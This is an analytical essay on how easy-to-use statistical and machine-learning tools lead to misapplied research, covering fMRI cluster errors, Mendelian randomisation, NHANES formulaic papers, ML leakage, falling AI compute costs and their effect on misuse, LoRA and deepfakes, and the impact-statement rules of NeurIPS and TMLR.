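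Many researchers used a home-made rule instead of the packaged formula. They set a cut-off of 0.001 and accepted any cluster of at least 10 voxels. In tests by Eklund and colleagues, this rule did even worse than the formula, producing false alarms in 50% to 90% of analyses with every tool but one.

Fewer studies were affected than the headlines suggested. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, the 2016 paper said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", but Nichols later explained that this was the total number of fMRI studies. A follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the formula with the 0.01 cut-off. Some of their findings may still hold, because a strong effect would survive a better method. The follow-up added that most of these studies can never be checked, because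 few laboratories archived their data.

The same lack of shared data helps explain why the error went undetected for so long. Scans are expensive, so developers had mostly tested their methods on simulated data, which lacked the complicated correlations found in real brain scans. Eklund and colleagues could run their test only because other laboratories had begun sharing scans online.

### Mendelian randomisation on a web page

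Mendelian randomisation tests whether one thing causes another, for example whether high cholesterol causes heart disease. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so if the variants that raise cholesterol are also more common in people with heart disease, cholesterol is probably a cause. *Two-sample Mendelian randomization* (Hartwig, Davies and colleagues, 2017) lists three conditions for the method to be valid. The variants must be associated with the supposed cause, they must share no common cause with the disease, and they must affect the disease only through the supposed cause. A variant that raises cholesterol and separately thickens the blood would break the third condition, and ruling this out requires knowledge of the biology as well as computation.

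The two-sample version of Mendelian randomization needs only published summary results, so users don't have to apply for anyone's data. The MR-Base website made the method even easier to use. According to *Using the MR-Base platform to investigate risk factors and drug targets*, it combined the results of more than 20,000 genetic studies with an interface that runs the analysis. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (2024) reduces the method to finding genetic variants that predict the supposed cause and testing whether they are associated with the outcome, but warns that this simple recipe is unreliable without careful thought.

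Use of the method then grew very quickly. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, report that the platform had about 20,000 users in 2020 and 150,000 in 2025. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, counted just over 6,500 published studies in 2024 alone. Hemani and colleagues looked through the hundred or so most recent papers and judged that most showed signs of low quality, including clear errors of method and pairs of variables that nobody had good reason to compare. They inspected the papers informally, without a published scoring scheme, so we can't use their judgment to estimate the share of studies outside the scope conditions. However, Hemani works in the Bristol unit that built MR-Base, which has little reason to exaggerate the faults of papers that use its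 tool.

Nearly all the growth in users came from China, where hospitals and universities put strong pressure on staff to publish, so incentives could be the whole explanation. Data from Hemani and colleagues help to separate incentives from ease of use, because general pressure to publish should have raised submissions on other subjects too. At the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, submissions from China on other subjects grew by about 29% a year (doubling every 2.7 years), while submissions that used Mendelian randomisation grew by about 78% a year (doubling every 1.2 years).

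Between 2020 and 2024, the method's share of submissions from the UK rose from 6.0% to 17.8%, and its share of submissions from China rose from 7.9% to 21.5%. The share roughly tripled in both countries, although their incentives to publish differ. In the UK, 289 organisations had signed a declaration against judging researchers by publication metrics alone, compared with 9 in China. This suggests that something about the method itself attracted people. Ease of use is the obvious candidate, although a passing fashion would produce the same figures. Pressure to publish then helps to explain why the total from China is so large.

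Some of these papers come from *paper mills*, companies that write manuscripts for paying clients. Hemani and colleagues found one advertising Mendelian randomisation papers. Paper mills aren't honest users, so their output isn't strictly misapplication, but nobody knows what share of the papers they produce. Newcomers who follow a tutorial can produce equally formulaic papers. Searches per user on the platform have also risen steeply, which may mean that people are trying one pair of variables after another until they find an association.

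Many of the weaknesses are visible to anyone who looks. *PLOS One* received nearly 1,800 of these studies in 2024. That April, its staff began requiring a completed checklist and confirmation in a second data set before a paper could go to an academic editor. Pruller and colleagues report that staff were soon issuing close to 100% of the rejections, and that acceptances fell. The share of errors that go undetected therefore depends partly on how hard journals look for them. This was much less true of brain imaging, where readers could see the cut-off but could not identify the false alarms.

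### The mistakes that packages remove

Packaged software also prevents errors. Two genetic studies may count opposite versions of the same gene, and an analyst who combines them without reversing the sign of one effect can make a harmful effect look protective. Hemani and colleagues recall that some studies made mistakes like this when combining data sets by hand, and think automation has since made simple errors much rarer. Automation has also opened the field to researchers with less money and training. Papers on the subject have had lead authors from 62 countries, up from 45 in 2020.

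A package that prevents coding errors can make each analysis more accurate on average even as the number of misapplications goes up. *MendelianRandomization v0.5.0*, which describes another package for the method, says that the software makes the analysis simpler to run, but that users still have to choose sensible causes and outcomes, find plausible variants and interpret the results with care. It adds that nobody can write code for these parts. *A Guide for Understanding and Designing Mendelian Randomization Studies* warns that people may now publish without fully understanding their data or the method.

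The most harmful case in this field came from papers in prestigious journals, not from the many formulaic papers in minor ones. Some researchers used newer, "non-linear" versions of Mendelian randomisation, and their findings entered clinical guidelines before others discovered important flaws in the methods. Retractions followed. Each error probably did far more harm than an error in a formulaic paper would have. An easy interface leads more people to use a method, but the reputation of the author and journal may do more to get a wrong result adopted.

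### One survey and thousands of papers

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits around 10,000 people every two years and publishes the results, which covered over 700 variables in the latest round. Free R and Python packages download the data and help analyse them. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

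These papers usually use a regression with a p-value, a method that is old and sound but that is also valid only under certain conditions. When an analyst tests one hypothesis chosen in advance, a p-value below 0.05 means that an association at least that strong would appear less than one time in 20 if no real one existed. An analyst who tests hundreds of pairs of variables will find many with p-values below 0.05 by chance.

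Suchak and colleagues checked this with the 28 papers on depression, each of which reported a significant association with a different factor or a different version of one. They treated the papers as a single study with 28 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

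$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{0.05\,k}{m\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of tests. The findings up to that $k$ survive. For $m=28$ the sum in brackets is about 3.93, so the limit for the 15th smallest p-value is 0.0068. The papers on muscle mass and on a waist measurement shared 14th and 15th place with p-values of 0.008, and narrowly failed. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived.

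That doesn't make the other 15 false. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the right number of tests is debatable, and 28 may be too low because it leaves out unpublished tests. They also found that 10 of 14 papers on a measure of inflammation used only some of the available years of data. Two of the papers examined diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results would also break the p-value's conditions, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did this.

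A wrong or oversimplified answer can get more attention than a better one. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful analysis of the NHANES health survey in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared once the researchers adjusted for diet and access to food. Three simpler papers reported the link without these adjustments. Those three had received 30 citations, and the careful analysis had received two. Maupin and colleagues also found 411 papers that repeated another paper's comparison. Such duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled.

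Suchak and colleagues suggest that journals reject formulaic papers with a standard letter, which describes such studies as "very easy to do, owing to ready-to-use R and Python packages". The packages alone don't seem to have caused the surge, since one of the R packages dates from 2016, six years earlier. AI chatbots can't have started it either, since they became widely available only at the end of 2022, when the yearly count had already jumped to 33. Authors in China wrote 2 of the 25 papers from 2014–2020 and 292 of the 316 after that, which suggests that incentives, paper mills or shared templates drove much of the increase.

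Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, tracked the number of publications based on each of 36 health data sources and forecast each total from its trend up to 2022. The totals for nine sources rose well above their forecasts. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. The number of papers from China grew 4.2-fold in three years, and the number from the rest of the world grew 1.9-fold.

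Spick and colleagues note that eight of the nine sources have some form of open access, often through an interface that lets programs fetch the data automatically. But other sources had such interfaces and no surge in papers. Between 2022 and 2025, papers based on gnomAD, a catalogue of human genetic variation, grew only 1.1-fold, and those based on the Cancer Genome Atlas fell by a fifth. By contrast, papers based on TriNetX, a collection of patient records open only to institutions with a licence, grew eightfold, mostly in the United States. Easy access to data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a surge. The fast-growing sources all seem to work with a ready-made template. Most studies of one US database of death records, for example, used the same program and the same sequence of steps. The excess of 11,577 papers is not a count of bad ones, because new data can also attract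 good work, as may have happened with the UK Biobank.

### Leaks in machine learning

Many scientists in other fields made a mistake called *leakage* when they took up machine learning. Leakage occurs when information that a model would not have in real use gets into its training or testing, which makes the model seem better than it is. For example, if scans of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient.

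*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified problems in 329 papers. These included 53 of the 100 papers in a neuropsychiatry review and all 62 in a radiology review. The reviewers were looking for problems, so these figures can't be taken as rates for science as a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where many people believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older method. Every paper that claimed this failed to reproduce because of leakage. Without the leaks, the complex models were not meaningfully better. None of the errors was visible from the papers alone, so ordinary readers must have missed nearly all of them.

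This is strong evidence of hidden misapplication but weak evidence that ease of use caused it, because nobody compared people who used simple tools with people who wrote their own. One of the 20 reviews covered computer security, a field full of skilled programmers, and found problems in all 30 papers it examined. Some forms of leakage are textbook mistakes, but others are open research problems that even an expert could get wrong. Rewards may also contribute, since papers that fail to replicate tend to be cited more than those that replicate.

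Similar problems persist in the physical sciences and engineering, where Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), complain of weak comparisons and selective reporting. A neural network usually starts from random numbers, so each training run gives a different test score, and researchers who evaluate their own models can retrain until they get a score they like. Faster training makes this easier, and the published score doesn't show how many runs came before it.

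### When an AI agent chooses the method

An AI agent can choose the method, write the code, run it and draft the paper, whereas someone using a web page still has to choose the analysis. Hemani and colleagues report that developers are already connecting Mendelian randomisation tools to language models, so that someone who knows very little about the subject can produce a whole paper from public data. Maupin and colleagues describe a subtler risk, that a well-meaning researcher may use a language model in place of a colleague from another field and get working code without the colleague's judgement about whether the question is reasonable.

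There is much less evidence on how agents behave than on how many papers people publish. Spick and colleagues could not distinguish a paper mill's output from the output of many individuals each using a language model. Journals don't collect the information that would help. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) pointed out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposed that researchers keep a short record as they work.

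None of these studies tested whether an agent notices when data violate a method's assumptions. Such an experiment would need fairly few resources. *Assessing Inference Methods* (Ferman, 2019) describes a simple check that researchers could run on their own analyses, in which they replace the real outcomes with random numbers, repeat the test many times and count how often it finds a significant effect. If a test with a nominal 5% error rate finds one far more often than that, its results on the real data are suspect. Ferman found problems this way in settings where researchers would not normally suspect any. An experimenter could give agents some of the same settings and see how many run such a check without being told to.

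The simplest version of the check uses independent random numbers, so it would probably have missed the problem in brain imaging, which came from correlations in real scans. If an agent ran this check and reported no problems, its user could become more confident in a wrong result.

An agent could reduce misapplication if it checked a method's assumptions every time, even when a person would find the check tedious and skip it. But a widely used agent would also act like a default setting. If it tended to choose the wrong method for a certain kind of data, it would do so for everyone with such data, much as FSL offered every user the same lax cut-off.

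## Who else gains when a computation becomes cheaper?

Malicious use, unlike misapplication, usually depends on the method working. A general speed-up makes voice-imitation fraud cheaper, though it doesn't give swindlers a new idea for a crime. More people can then afford to commit the fraud, and the richest swindlers can do more of it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these two consequences. In their model, a developer invests a sum $i$ in training an AI model. The hardware turns the money into $f_h(i)$ operations, and the algorithms turn the operations into performance:

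$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big).$$

Better chips raise $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$. Either way, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. They call the second result the *performance effect*: a given sum buys more performance, even for the developer who already spends the most.

They consider three kinds of actors: large investors who develop the most advanced models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. The figures below are invented. Suppose that a dangerous capability X needs a model that would cost $1 billion to train today, and that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Each cell shows what the model an actor can afford would cost to train at today's efficiency.

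| Year | Large investor | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 1 | $1 billion (X) | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 3 | $100 billion | $1 billion (X) | $10 million |
| 5 | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion (X) |

The individual reaches X in the fifth year, but by then the large investor is far beyond it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments should therefore watch these investors most closely, and society should prepare before everyone else catches up.

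In the table, the company is two years behind the large investor. A new method that everyone adopts at once brings both dates forward equally, so the delay stays at two years. A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens the delay. If efficiency improves a hundredfold a year, it falls to one year. Publication also shortens the delay if large investors were already using the method in secret, because then only everyone else gains.

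### Will the largest investors really be first?

Pilz and colleagues point out several simplifications in their analysis, including the assumption that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and thieves may steal others. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The individual in the table waits four years longer than the large investor, but someone who downloads a model may wait only one. For that person, a method that makes models cheaper to run matters more than one that makes them cheaper to train.

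Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large model. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would miss such tools. A large developer may also fail to notice that its own model has a dangerous capability, and users could discover it first.

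The model also holds budgets constant. The largest investors have raised theirs much faster than everyone else, which strengthens the conclusion that they will be first.

Ceilings on performance weaken it. Once software reads handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, further investment buys very little and latecomers catch up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when this happens. They compared a leader whose effective computation grows as $b^t$ with a developer on a fixed budget, who benefits only from better hardware and algorithms and whose computation grows as $a^t$, with $b>a>1$. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between them shrinks to zero. If it has no limit, then for reasonably regular measures the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, where $C$ is the computation. At exactly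 that rate the gap settles at a constant:

$$\log(t\log b)-\log(t\log a)=\log\frac{\log b}{\log a}.$$

Whether a leading developer's advantage lasts can depend on how it is measured. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. A developer who always has a ninetieth of the leader's computation therefore makes about twice as many errors. The gap between their error rates, however, shrinks from one percentage point when the leader's rate is 1% to a hundredth of a point when it is 0.01%. A company that automates a million decisions a day would still care about the smaller gap, because it would make 200 mistakes a day instead of 100, but someone sending fraudulent messages would hardly notice. The leader's advantage gives the public little protection against crimes that need only a good enough model, unless the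 leader uses it for defence.

### How fast costs are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in under 18 months.

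Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. Prices can therefore fall without any improvement in the algorithms. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors also cover the companies' losses, so users may be paying less than the computation costs.

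Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open models, which should sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, a factor of about three a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest, most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

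Estimates vary a great deal. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* had earlier reported that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. One reason for the variation is that it measured the price of a fixed amount of text, and newer models often write much more text to answer the same question.

These figures all concern the cost of running models. For training, an earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the measured total saving was 7.9-fold,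 rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that help more at larger scales. The more important one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. This is a serious objection to the idea that better algorithms mainly widen access. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

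*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, research done under tighter budgets might help small developers more.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that better techniques matter most below the frontier, where they have produced small, cheap models that perform as well as much larger ones once did. This appears to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but both findings can be true. Someone who trains a model from scratch on a small budget may gain little from recent methods, while someone who downloads a small model from a well-funded developer, as a criminal would usually prefer to do, gains a lot.

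### One paper's share

Suppose that a harmful task takes $1 million of computation today and a criminal gang can afford $10,000. The cost has to fall 100-fold. At 13-fold a year, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13}\approx 1.80\ \text{years},$$

or about 21 and a half months. Now suppose someone publishes a method that cuts the cost by 20%. The gang can afford the task sooner by

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 13}\approx 0.087\ \text{years}\approx 32\ \text{days}.$$

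The second formula doesn't include the original cost or the gang's budget, so the answer is 32 days for every task that follows this trend. Honest users gain the same 32 days. The answer does depend on how fast costs are falling anyway.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time gained from a 20% saving | Time gained from a 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 19 days | 59 days |
| 13-fold | 32 days | 99 days |
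| 4.7-fold | 53 days | 164 days |

A method therefore makes more difference in a field where little else is improving. If only new methods lowered costs, the price would never fall to the gang's level without them, and the calculation would be meaningless.

The example assumes that the rest of the trend continues unchanged, which is reasonable for one minor paper. But the trend consists partly of such papers. Between eleven and twelve separate savings of 20% would produce a whole year's 13-fold fall. Hundreds of authors could each correctly conclude that their own paper hardly matters, even though their papers together made the task affordable. A method that others build on may also speed up the trend, which would bring the date forward by more than 32 days.

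Overlap between methods, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If it shrank a 20% saving in the same proportion as the savings that Gundlach and colleagues combined (to about two thirds on a logarithmic scale), the saving would be 14% and the 32 days would become 21.

The example also assumes that the gang adopts the method at once. If the method takes two years to reach the software the gang uses, it can't bring forward a date less than two years away. Computation may also be only a small part of a crime's cost. If it makes up a tenth of the gang's expenses, with the rest going on staff and moving the money, a 20% saving on computation lowers the total by only 2%.

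The calculation fails completely for a method that makes an infeasible task feasible. Suppose a task requires checking all $2^{60}$ combinations of 60 items. A computer that checks a billion a second would need more than 36 years. A new method that needs only $60^3=216{,}000$ steps would finish in a fraction of a millisecond. At 13-fold a year, ordinary progress would take 11 years to achieve the same reduction.

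The author might not notice how important the method is. With 10 items, the old method needs 1,024 steps and the new one 1,000, a saving of about 2%. Small tests also understate the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, a real but milder example. An author can therefore learn more about the risk from how the saving changes with the size of the problem than from the percentage saved in a benchmark.

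### When defenders or the public gain more

Cheaper computation most helps people who had too little of it. Suppose a telephone company carries 10 million calls a day and can check them for imitated voices at one cent a call. Checking them all would cost $100,000 a day, but the company has only $50,000, so it checks half. If a new method halves the cost, the company can check every call. A swindler who makes 1,000 fake calls a day, also at one cent each, would save $5 a day. The swindler's main difficulties are finding people to deceive and collecting the money, and the new method doesn't help with either.

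The swindler could gain the advantage instead if they got hold of the company's detector. Faster computation would then let them try thousands of slightly different voices in private until one passes.

Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers can use their better models for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Even where performance has reached a ceiling, a large developer can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can. But defence takes more than computation. A security tool may need access to private networks and permission to act on them, and a tool that protects people from manipulation may have to read their messages.

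In some fields, attackers have an advantage that defenders may not overcome even with better models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of defenders who have a very capable protein predictor but still can't easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. They suggest controls on physical inputs such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which work however little computing power the design takes.

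The public gains directly when useful services get cheaper, and Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do. A speed-up can also reduce misapplication. If fitting a model takes a tenth of the time, some analysts who relied on approximate cross-validation have time to run the exact version, which fails less often.

### Has a general speed-up caused a known harm?

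To show that a faster method has increased harm, someone would need evidence that offenders used it and would have done less harm without it. Such evidence is scarce. Offenders seldom reveal which optimiser they used, and the effect of a 20% saving would be very hard to see in crime statistics because, on Roodman and Bye's figures, costs ordinarily fall by about that much in a month.

The closest case involves *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which its inventors introduced in 2021 as a cheap way to adapt large language models to particular tasks. Ordinary retraining changes every number in a model's matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

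$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The user then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. The computation doesn't fall by as much, because the full model still has to run at every training step. The correction also fits in a small file that is easy to share.

People later used LoRA to teach image generators to depict particular people. In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) find that methods like this one offer unprecedented creative opportunities but also make it easier to produce deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, without their consent. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that a single website hosted nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making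 deepfakes of identifiable people. They describe the tools as intended for sexualised images of women who had not consented.

This is good evidence that a general-purpose method made a serious abuse easier, but it doesn't show how much of the abuse LoRA caused. Offenders also needed openly released image generators, photographs of their victims, and a website that would host the tools. Face-swapping software had let people make similar images since about 2017, several years before LoRA. A count of tools also doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

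Most faster methods save time on work that people already do, whereas LoRA let one person adapt a large model and share the result with thousands of others, who didn't have to train anything themselves.

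## What do conferences and journals ask, and what do authors write?

Conferences and journals can't keep a method secret. NeurIPS, for example, accepts papers already posted online, and rejecting a paper doesn't take the method down. But most researchers want the prestige of acceptance, so a venue can make them think about misuse and write down their conclusions. NeurIPS has tried this in two ways since 2020, first with a free-form statement and then with a checklist, and both made an allowance for general-purpose methods.

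### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact. The section didn't count towards the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked. The organisers also let them write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen".

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones to see whether the authors had opted out. They concluded that 185 had, about 10% of the total. Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous, and the researchers counted 45 of these as opt-outs, so the rate could be from 7% to 11% depending on how the ambiguous ones are classified. Opt-out rates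 differed between subjects by much more than that.

| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All subjects | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

On these figures, theory and optimisation accounted for 17% of the papers and about 43% of the opt-outs. The authors who opted out followed the rules, and about three quarters of authors in both fields wrote something, though the organisers had excused many of them. But optimisation produces methods like Muon, and a quarter of its papers included nothing about possible effects.

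The median statement was 138 words long, and the shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from the paper that introduced GPT-3, whose authors included people who had worked mainly on the questions such statements address. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Authors also disagreed about what counted as an impact. Some discussed only effects on their own technical field, and others only effects that were new to their work or likely to appear within months.

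The statements leaned positive, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and only 37% contained any synonym of "limitation". Counting words is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge, because an author can describe a limitation without using the word. Another team read 300 of the statements closely and found that 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness and 19% privacy.

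All this evidence comes from a single year, when authors had little guidance and no good examples to copy. NeurIPS dropped the statement requirement the next year, so we can't tell from it how well the requirement would have worked once people were used to it.

### The checklist that replaced them

The organisers of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility, limitations and effects on society. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the organisers still encouraged authors to write an impact statement, but now wanted it to focus on negative effects.

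The new arrangement gave authors a reason to write less about negative effects, because any discussion of them in the paper now counted towards the page limit. The organisers added a page to make room for this discussion, but authors could use that page for another experiment.

The rules for 2026 are similar. NeurIPS allows nine pages for the main text, not counting the checklist, where authors answer each question with yes, no or "N/A" and a short justification. The checklist is compulsory. *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024) still contains the template's warning that papers without one will be rejected before review. The easiest way to comply is therefore to write a sentence or two in the checklist.

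At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics review. The ethics reviewers comment on it, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" in the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harms. This policy is sensible if the aim is honesty, since a researcher who expects to be punished for admitting a weakness has a reason to leave it out.

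### The exemption for generic algorithms

In its guidance on the impact question, NeurIPS accepts that much research is foundational and has no particular application, but it asks authors to mention a harmful application if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, authors can legitimately point out that people could use better generative models to make deepfakes for disinformation, but they don't need to point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake generators faster. The checklists attached to Fang and colleagues' 2025 paper on gradient boosting and to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contain the same wording.

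The practical case for this exemption is strong. If every paper on optimisers carried the same sentence about deepfakes, readers would learn nothing from it and soon stop reading it. (Whether authors are morally responsible for such uses is a separate question.) But the exemption depends on how general a method is, not on how much difference it makes. A researcher who makes image generators slightly better is expected to report a direct path to deepfakes, but one who makes every kind of network ten times cheaper to train is not.

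It can also be hard to tell whether a method is generic or has a direct path to misuse. LoRA's inventors presented it as an efficient way to adapt language models, so they could reasonably have considered it generic. Its path to deepfakes of real people went through other people's image generators and a website that hosted the results. Those steps are easy to see now, but an author applying the "direct path" test in 2021 could have concluded in good faith that no such path existed.

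The exemption covers only the use of a working method for a bad purpose. In the next item of its guidance, NeurIPS asks all authors to consider harm from incorrect results and from unintentional misuse, with no exception for optimisers. If an author finds that networks trained with a new optimiser sometimes memorise their examples, as happened with a simplified form of Muon, the author needn't mention deepfakes but should consider what would happen if someone relied on such a network. This duty is easy to overlook because the exemption comes first and has a memorable example, while the item about incorrect results has none.

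NeurIPS asks for much of the relevant information in its checklist item on limitations. It tells authors to point out strong assumptions, examine how well the results hold up when these fail, and reflect on how they might fail in practice. An author who does this thoroughly has written down much of the method's scope conditions. But because this item is about the paper's claims and a separate one covers its impact on society, an author can complete both without connecting a failed assumption to the patient or shopkeeper it would harm.

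In a note to reviewers in its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS gives two examples of a clear ethics concern, one for which a reviewer needs no expert advice. The first is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and the second is a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method". The reviewer can ask for a revision or recommend rejection. Nearly every general-purpose method is dual-use in the common sense, so a reviewer may apply this note to a paper whose author relied on the exemption.

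The review form lists eight specific kinds of ethical concern, including privacy, discrimination and environmental impact. The closest to misapplication is "safety and security", which hardly describes a silent failure such as a confidence interval that is too narrow. In practice, a reviewer worried about such a failure would have to raise it as a technical limitation.

### How TMLR handles the same difficulty

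TMLR adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS, and NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) shares much of their wording. TMLR acknowledges that general-purpose methods are hard to assess, but it doesn't exempt them. It expects authors to discuss potential harms and malicious use where applicable, and asks them to avoid "excessive speculation". The International Conference on Machine Learning's guidelines (ICML, 2023) were closer to the NeurIPS checklist, and gave a "direct path to negative applications" as an example of what authors might discuss.

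TMLR also separates a method from the application its authors chose to demonstrate it. If that application is incidental and potentially harmful, authors should replace it, but still note the possible misuses. The journal's deliberately extreme example is to classify birds instead of people's ethnicity. Noting the misuses matters for general-purpose methods such as optimisers, because authors can nearly always find a harmless benchmark. Changing the benchmark makes the paper less offensive without changing what anyone else can do with the optimiser.

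TMLR gives authors more guidance on malicious use than NeurIPS does, but less on misapplication and incorrect results. It lists seven kinds of harm to consider, including weapons, surveillance, deception and damage to people's livelihoods. Only the question about serious accidents and security holes comes close to covering what happens when a method gives a wrong answer.

### What authors of general-purpose methods have written

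Ghosh and colleagues discussed both misuse and misapplication in the impact statement for their approximate cross-validation method. They wrote that accurate evaluation makes machine learning more effective at whatever people use it for, so it could improve medical diagnosis but also help people spread false information or erode privacy. They also advised "the buyer to beware", because the approximations might fail without warning in some cases that matter. They added that they had judged their method only by how closely it matched exact cross-validation, which researchers don't fully understand either, and that they expected their method to fail where exact cross-validation fails.

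This statement is more candid than most of its kind, but it doesn't specify the risks, so it gives an analyst no reason to be more careful with one data set than with another. Ghosh and colleagues could not have cited the later research on high-leverage points, but they could have mentioned that the models in their three main experiments had at most 99 parameters and suggested a few exact refits for anyone whose model was very different.

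Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) give a more specific warning in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*. They studied CEVAE, a neural network method that estimates the effect of a treatment from ordinary records instead of an experiment. Such estimates go wrong when something influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If wealthier patients are more likely to get a drug and also live longer for other reasons, the drug will look better than it is. Often the records don't contain wealth, only rough signs of it such as postcode and occupation. CEVAE's inventors hoped it could reconstruct the hidden factor from such signs, called *proxies*, with very few assumptions.

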